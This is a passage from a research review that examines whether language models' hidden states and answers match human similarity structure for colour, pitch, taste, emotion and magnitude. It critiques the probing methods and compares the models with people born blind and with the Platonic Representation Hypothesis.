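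A second test gave far higher scores but is weaker evidence about the models. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from hidden states to the CIELAB position of each chip, and found that it explained about three-quarters of the variance beyond a shuffled control. They represented each chip by mixing the hidden states of its names in proportion to how many people had used each one. If 40 people called a chip green and 11 called it blue, its representation was 40 parts "green" to 11 parts "blue". These proportions already contain a lot of information about a chip's position. A linear map could probably recover the positions even if random numbers replaced each colour word's hidden state. The control didn't rule this out, because it shuffled the chips' positions and not the words. This would explain why even simple word counts scored at least 0.70. Shuffling the hidden states among the 18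 names would be a better control.

Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Colour names matched less well if they often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they describe many kinds of thing. Abdou and colleagues also tried two early models trained on images or video as well as text and found no major difference.

### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion

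Singh and Chopra tested Gemma-7B, Qwen-3-4B and two Llama models against the human ratings of colour, pitch and taste that Marjieh and colleagues compiled. For emotion words, they used published ratings of how pleasant, arousing and controlling each feeling is. They scored every layer with both a Spearman correlation over all pairs and a Procrustes comparison of two-dimensional maps.

The match was generally weak in the early layers, strongest somewhere in the middle and weaker again towards the end. For colour, the best layer of Llama-3-8B arranged the hex codes in a circle much like the human colour wheel. Qwen's match for colour recovered briefly in the later layers before falling again, which Singh and Chopra could not explain. The match for emotion held up best in the later layers. The prompt may have helped, because it asked for a description of a person with a given feeling, and the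 next words depend on that feeling.

The tones formed a smooth arc from low to high. This is a weaker result than the pitch spiral from GPT-3's ratings, because an arc can appear even if the model doesn't treat tones an octave apart as similar. Multidimensional scaling often bends a straight line into an arc when the items at the two ends differ from the middle about as much as they differ from each other. The hidden states evidently put the tones in order, which a model could do from the size of the numbers alone.

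Taste matched better as a map than pair by pair. Singh and Chopra take this to mean that the models miss the finer relations between tastes. That may be right, but the two measures also give different scores to unrelated data. The Procrustes score is 1 minus half the squared distance that remains after the best rotation. If both maps have the same overall size, two random maps of ten points score nearly 0.4 on average, compared with about 0.2 for 25 points. A rank correlation between unrelated matrices averages zero. With only ten tastes, the map score was therefore likely to be higher than the pairwise one.

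The human data for taste may also have lowered the pairwise score, because similarities calculated from confusions can include many ties at zero. The order in which the senses peaked is also hard to explain. Taste peaked first, followed by pitch, colour and emotion, and Singh and Chopra suggest that simpler structures form earlier. Taste may instead have peaked first because its prompts end with the name of the taste, so the last token has at least part of the relevant word from the start. But emotion peaked last even though its prompts also end with the key word.

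### Colour descriptions in several languages

Loyola and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used colour descriptions written by people. One collection has 8,521 everyday descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and another has 21,364 inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". They also used a set of 122 standard colour chips. For five text-only models and one multimodal model, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and used CKA to compare the averages with CIELAB.

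For the descriptions, the scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2. They were higher for the standard chips and fell less in the later layers, but much of that advantage came from the small number of chips. When the researchers cut the everyday English descriptions from up to 1,000 to 122, the number of chips, the text-only models' last-layer scores rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.08–0.17. Only the number of descriptions had changed, so the increase is what the bias in CKA would produce. The peak scores rose less, to 0.20–0.26.

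In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the match for everyday English descriptions peaked at layer 0, before the models had combined any words. A likely reason is that similar colours share words. "Dark green" and "light green" both contain "green", so their averages are close together, as the colours are in CIELAB. Descriptions with a basic colour word also matched much better than those without one, such as "dull teal". In Llama, the match peaked at 0.36 with a basic colour word and 0.09 without. Loyola and colleagues take this difference as evidence that basic colour words anchor the perceptual structure. The difference could also arise if the score mostly reflected shared words, and a baseline that counted shared words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

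Descriptions of the same colours in two languages gave more similar arrangements, with scores between languages averaging 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people describe colours more than how colours look. This is plausible because speakers of many languages, for instance, describe colours as light or dark, so descriptions with the word for "light" will group together in each language whatever their hue.

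However, the gap between the two sets of scores is probably smaller than it looks. CIELAB has only three dimensions, while comparing languages involves two sets of hidden states with thousands of dimensions each, which raises the chance score. Most of the languages also had only a few hundred descriptions, which raises it further.

The bias could also affect the paper's explanation for the later decline. The researchers found that layers matched CIELAB better when their hidden states varied in more independent directions, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.99. But such states also score higher by chance. For all six models, the correlation was highest on the smallest set, the 122 chips, which is consistent with this bias.

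Hidden states can contain a lot of information about colour even when their CKA score is low. A simple classifier using Mistral's sixth layer could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier can pick out the few directions that matter, whereas CKA compares the whole arrangement, including everything unrelated to colour. Loyola and colleagues also report that layers with higher CKA scores did better on such tasks, citing a correlation of 0.70 in one case. But only 12.5% of their 120 correlations between measures of alignment and task accuracy were significant, so the link is not very reliable.

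### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Singh and Chopra report a clear colour wheel inside the models, while Loyola and colleagues report only a weak match with human perception. The two studies' methods for colour differ in almost every respect.

| | Singh and Chopra | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | Hex codes | Mostly people's descriptions |
| Number of colours | 14 | 122 to several thousand per language |
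| Hidden state used | Last token | Average of all tokens |
| Compared with | Human similarity ratings | CIELAB |
| Main measures | Spearman and Procrustes | CKA |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |

The text probably matters most. A hex code specifies one exact colour, while a name like "garden's darkest night" is so vague that neither a model nor a person could place it accurately in CIELAB. Researchers could compare the hidden states with simple distances between red, green and blue values to find out how much the models add to what the codes already contain.

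The test with Ekman's 14 lights was also easier because the lights differ mainly in hue and are spread around most of the colour wheel. Free descriptions include pale, dark and greyish colours too, many of which are close together.

The choice of token alone can change a result. When Loyola and colleagues used the last token instead of the average, the peak score for everyday descriptions fell from 0.20 to 0.03 in the smaller Gemma model but rose from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama. The human ratings and model size are less likely to explain the difference between the two studies, because CIELAB distances correlate fairly well with human ratings and the models are similar in size.

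In both studies, the last layer is a poor place to look for colour perception. Neither study gives much support to a stronger claim about where in a model it is located, since the peak layer changes with the text and the method.

Models that take images as input also arrange colours in a loop. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, gave three multimodal models images of shapes in 100 hues and examined the states that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The three models' arrangements were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The models bunched greens together, which the researchers attribute to the influence of colour words. But the researchers spaced the hues evenly on HSV, a colour wheel from computer graphics with a wide stretch that also looks green to people. A comparison with CIELAB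 would show whether the models bunch greens more than people do.

### Telling a text-only model to see or hear

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a cue to "see" or "hear" moved the hidden states of the text-only Qwen3 closer to those of an image or sound model. The other studies so far treat hidden states as something fixed that a prompt brings out.

The effect appeared only when the model wrote a continuation. When the researchers read the hidden states straight after the caption, adding a cue lowered the match. They therefore let the model write 128 more tokens and averaged its hidden states over those tokens and across all layers. Writing a continuation improved the match even without a cue, and the right cue improved it further. Longer continuations helped up to 256 tokens, but at 512 the match could decline as the text drifted off the subject.

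Without a cue, the model responded to a caption about fried rice in an omelette by writing about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard and a cultural centre. With the cue to see, it described the rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods. But the cue could also make the match worse, as when a caption about a map of a Martian crater named Suess led the model to speculate about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

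The simplest explanation is that the cue changes what the model writes, and its states then reflect the new text. Wang and colleagues' tests support this. When they rewrote a visual continuation to be about sound, the model's states matched the image model less and the sound model more, and the reverse rewriting had the opposite effect. The model has evidently learned what the dish looks like, but it may not represent that appearance until it describes it. Giving the finished description to a different text-only model, without any cue, would show whether the words alone are enough to produce the match.

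When Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the cue to imagine seeing the scene also slightly raised its accuracy, from 64.8% to 67.1%. The cue did not improve calculation or translation.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in text and image models, using a similar set of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and no cues. The best pair of layers in Qwen3-8B and an image model shared 14% of their neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance and 54% for two image models. With cleaner and more informative captions, the best pairs of text and image models shared over 30%. Poor captions therefore account for some of the gap, but text and image models still share far fewer neighbours than two image models do.

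Neighbours in such a small collection are also not very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a language model and an image model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so the two models agree. In a large one, the image model finds cars in the same pose and the language model finds captions about the same make. When the researchers counted a fixed 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but not fine detail.

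Wang and colleagues used about a thousand items per test, so their cues may have improved only this broad grouping. An image model's neighbours may also differ from the ones people would choose. To test directly whether "seeing" makes a text-only model represent colours more like we do, researchers could try the same cues with colour names and compare the hidden states with human similarity ratings. They could do the same with tones.

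## From matching answers to shared representations

It takes three inferences to get from a close match between a model's answers and people's to the conclusion that both represent colour or pitch in the same way. Each inference needs its own evidence.

| Inference | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The answers agree, so they have the same structure | Agreement in detail as well as overall | Broad groups alone can produce a high correlation, as they do for CIELAB |
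| The answers have the same structure, so the internal states do too | The model answers from states arranged in that way | The model calculates from codes or recalls published facts |
| The internal states have the same structure, so the model represents the sense as people do | The structure concerns the sense, and the model uses it | The structure comes from something else, or has no effect on the answers |

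Suppose a program stores Ekman's 91 ratings and looks one up whenever someone asks how similar two colours are. Its answers match the human ratings exactly, so a map of them shows the colour wheel. But the program stores only a list of pairs, with no representation of any single colour, and it can't rate a colour outside the list. A program that calculates ratings from hex codes could handle new colours, again without storing a wheel.

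Finding a wheel in a model's hidden states would rule out the simple lookup program, but it wouldn't by itself show that the states concern colour, since the months of the year also form a circle. The wheel could come from the codes in the prompt, or be a by-product that the model never uses. To test whether a model uses such a structure, researchers can alter the hidden states and check whether the answers change.

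### Weber's law inside a model

Cacioli tested both the structure and whether models use it, although for quantities described in text rather than sensations. Under Weber's law, whether someone can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 12 dots from 10, or 120 from 100. Distance on a logarithmic scale also depends on ratio, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. If a model's hidden states have this spacing and the model uses it, its mistakes should depend on ratios too.

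Cacioli gave Llama and Mistral sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For all three kinds of quantity, logarithmic spacing fitted the hidden states better than linear spacing in all 16 layers of the upper half of both models.

One possible reason is that small numbers are much more common than large ones in web text. According to a theory of efficient coding, a system that encounters small quantities more often than large ones should represent quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale. People and models could therefore share this structure for similar reasons. Training a model on text with different number frequencies would test this explanation, but Cacioli did not do so.

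The models' behaviour varied much more than their spacing. When asked which of two numbers was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Mistral also scored only 50% when comparing ordinary numerals, because it chose answers by their position. Qwen, which Cacioli added later as an exploratory test, had a Weber fraction of 0.18.

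Llama's 0.20 is weaker evidence of human-like judgment than it looks, partly because its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Llama's accuracy also rose only from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. If human errors follow the usual bell curve, someone who is right 75% of the time at a 20% difference would be right about 57% of the time at a 5% difference and almost 100% of the time at a threefold one. Many of Llama's mistakes therefore seem to have had little to do with the size of the difference, and some may have come from misreading the expressions.

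The models' chance-level results for durations and distances are hard to interpret because these questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days. The hidden states for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit. The models may have failed to convert the units, in which case the results are weak evidence about their ability to compare magnitudes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

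Cacioli tested whether the models used the spacing by pushing their hidden states along the direction that tracked magnitude. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In the later layer with the clearest logarithmic structure, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The two layers differed much less in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of a random one in the early layer and 2.3 times in the later one.

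The later layers might still use magnitude in a way that this test missed. Each hidden state has 4,096 values, and Cacioli found the direction from only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. But the result shows that clear structure in a layer is not enough to conclude that the model relies on it.

A model can also have the structure and still answer poorly. Before instruction tuning, Llama had equally clear logarithmic spacing but scored 50% because it couldn't follow the instructions.

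### People born blind

People born blind have learned about colour and light without seeing them, so they are a natural comparison for text-only models. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, sighted adults and adults born blind the same questions about whether someone would see or hear something. The person in the question might glance or stare at an object from right next to it, across the street or a block away.

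Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, which correlated highly with those of both models. Size, distance and duration also affected GPT-4's answers in a human-like way. Both models' answers reflected which situations make perception harder, but they underestimated how well people can see and hear, an error that a correlation doesn't detect.

Blind people also know how visual words relate to one another. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, analysed ratings of how similar verbs are in meaning, comparing the ratings of the study's blind and sighted participants with those of a separate sighted group. For verbs about light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", the correlation with the separate group was 0.93 for blind participants and 0.91 for sighted participants. For verbs of motion, it was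 0.72 for blind participants and 0.75 for sighted participants.

Bao and Hasson then selected the parts of a word embedding that best predicted each group's ratings. The selections overlapped strongly for verbs about light, but less for verbs of motion and verbs such as "learn". They conclude that blindness changes how people organise these concepts. This evidence is less direct than the ratings, because each selection was fitted to only about 105 pairs of verbs, and quite different selections might fit them almost equally well.

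Larger differences appear with animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the squared correlation between blind and sighted people's similarity judgments was 0.87 for verbs involving the mouth but only 0.37 for birds. Part of the drop probably reflects disagreement among blind people, whose judgments of birds correlated at 0.19 with one another, compared with 0.44 among sighted people.

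For colour, the result depends on the task. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the same foods into groups. People can evidently know a food's colour without treating it as important, much as models can rate the importance of a sense well but fail to mention it unprompted. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that blind people also vary more than sighted people in how they categorise colours.

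Blind people can partly share associations that seem to come from seeing. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They could have learned the association from language, and seeing the colours may strengthen it in sighted people.

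Similar answers can also involve different brain activity. Toro-Hernández and colleagues describe an experiment in which blind and sighted people had comparable reaction times, but sighted people used visual areas of the brain more when judging highly visual properties such as colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind.

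In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned blind people's brains to compare visual concepts, such as "rainbow", with ones they can perceive, such as "rain", and abstract ones, such as "justice". According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, the visual concepts produced different brain activity from both other kinds. So blind people don't seem to treat "rainbow" as just another abstract word.

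These findings make matching answers weaker evidence of matching internal states, since even two people can give matching answers while their internal states differ. The findings don't show that this always happens. Two brains could hold the same arrangement of colours in different places, just as two computers can store the same map in different parts of memory.

The comparison between blind people and text-only models also has limits, because blind people have other senses. They can feel how large an object is and hear a voice fade with distance, which would help with some of the questions about seeing and hearing. Colour is the closest comparison, because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about hue. Even for colour, a blind person can ask a sighted friend what red is like, while a model in training only receives text, though it receives far more words than anyone could hear in a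 lifetime.

### A lower bound on what language conveys

Marjieh and colleagues connect their results with research on blind people and suggest that both show how much people could learn about perception from language. They argue that a model's success sets a lower bound on the perceptual information in language. This argument is valid if everything the model used came from language, but in practice other sources can contribute.

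The question itself can contribute to a match. The hex codes may have raised GPT-4's colour score of 0.84, so its 0.79 with colour names is better evidence about language, and its 0.53 with descriptive tags is a more cautious estimate. The loudness result is almost no evidence of a shared representation, because simple subtraction might do as well.

Training on images is a more direct problem for the argument, because GPT-4's colour scores set a lower bound only on what text and images provide together. The two older models were trained without images and averaged about 0.69 with the same codes, so their scores are a safer basis for estimating what text alone provides.

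Fine-tuning a model on human ratings can also affect the bound, even if the model hasn't memorised them, because its score no longer depends on text alone. Fine-tuning may bring out what the model had already learned, but a model that knows two words are similar could also carry a rating over from one to the other, in which case the raters supplied part of the answer. A fine-tuned model's score is therefore useful for finding hidden knowledge, but it is not a strict lower bound.

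Even a clean result from a language model reflects what a huge text archive contains, which may be more than any person could learn from it. The archive includes colour-code tables, phonetics textbooks and discussions of music theory that most people never read. Blind people's judgments are better evidence of what a person can learn from language, although their other senses may have helped. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that language conveys a substantial part of how colours and visual words relate to one another, but they don't support a single figure for all the senses.

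### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model trained on text to develop some of the same internal structure as a system that sees. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and text both reflect the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should come to represent it similarly.

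Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which things occur together. The similarity between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose two colours each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 2%, the formula gives log 2, and if they do so in 0.5%, it gives −log 2. If pictures and descriptions both record every event without losing anything, these probabilities are the same in both, and so are the similarities the networks learn.

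Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on colour by building one map from how often colours occur together in images and others from language models' representations of colours. Both kinds of map roughly resembled the layout of CIELAB. This result is the hypothesis's most direct link to sensory judgments, and it offers an explanation for why text-only models can learn about colour. The explanation is incomplete, however, because colours that occur together don't always look alike. People often mention black and white together, for example.

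The colour maps also don't show that the networks converged on reality, because photographs and text both carry traces of human perception. Violet looks close to red because of how human vision works, even though their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Photographs store colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, and people choose colour words according to how things look to them. Two networks could therefore learn the same colour wheel from these data even if their models of the rest of the world were quite different.

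Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that was strong or weak agreement. They accepted that two networks can't fully converge if one receives information that the other never gets. For instance, a description may not capture what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

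Some later work supports the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions in meaning that match human judgments. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether one model's internal directions work in another. For each word, they found the direction in the hidden states that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used some words to fit a rotation between two models' directions, then applied it to other words. In one test, they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to another model's representation of a dog photograph. That model then reported an elephant.

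The method also had some effect in all 437 pairings tested between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. But the effect was 20% to 23% of what the receiving model's own direction produced, and about two-thirds of it also applied to related categories. Image models trained without category labels showed no such alignment. People chose the classifiers' 1,000 categories, so shared human categories may explain much of the result. The study concerned objects, and directions for colours or textures might not transfer as well.

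*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for networks that learn to give two views of the same scene similar representations. Under idealised conditions, such networks learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, even when trained separately. In the paper's experiments, a text model with 109 million parameters reached a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with a vision model, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Predicting the next token therefore seems to be an inefficient way to learn structure shared with vision.

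The theorem assumes that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, gives a counterexample in which one network records only a scene's colour and another only its size, and the two properties are unrelated. Each network gives identical representations to two complete views of the same scene, so both meet the training goal perfectly, but no rotation turns colour into size. Captions also break another of the theorem's assumptions because they leave out part of each scene. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better pairs of views improve alignment, but not as evidence that the theorem explains why.

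The strongest evidence against full convergence concerns detail. As described earlier, the overlap between image and text models nearly disappears in very large collections. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with better reasoning scores no longer align better with vision, contrary to the original trend. Longer captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even with 500-word captions, the RSA scores between text and image models were only 51% to 58% of the score between two vision models.

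Koepke and colleagues then compared only the three strongest directions of variation in each representation, and the RSA score was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they included all directions. The two kinds of model therefore share a broad layout but differ in the details. Gröger and colleagues found that models place the same items near each other but at different distances. Human similarity ratings measure such distances, so shared neighbours alone would not be enough to reproduce the ratings.

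Some similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA when compared with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Models with similar designs can process the same text similarly even before training. The bias in CKA described earlier may also have raised the scores.

Even full convergence would not show what the shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for this than similarity, and suggests looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for. For colour, that would mean changing a model's colour wheel and testing whether its answers about colour change as expected.

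### Similar structure and experience

A model could pass all these tests, with the same similarity structure as people in its answers and hidden states, and use that structure to judge colours, yet still experience nothing. Similarity structure consists only of relations, and relations can exist without experience. Ekman's printed table, for example, contains the human colour relations exactly without experiencing colour.

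People born blind judge verbs such as "glow" and "twinkle" almost exactly as sighted people do, although they have never had the visual experiences those words describe. They have other experiences, but the match in judgments doesn't depend on sharing the visual ones.

Whether a model experiences colour depends on what produces experience. Experience might arise in any system organised in the right way, or only in living bodies. Similarity judgments can't show which is true, because a model could give the same ratings in either case.

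A poor match can't rule out experience either. Colour-blind people see colours, but in the 93-colour study their judgments matched those of people with typical vision less closely than GPT-4's did.
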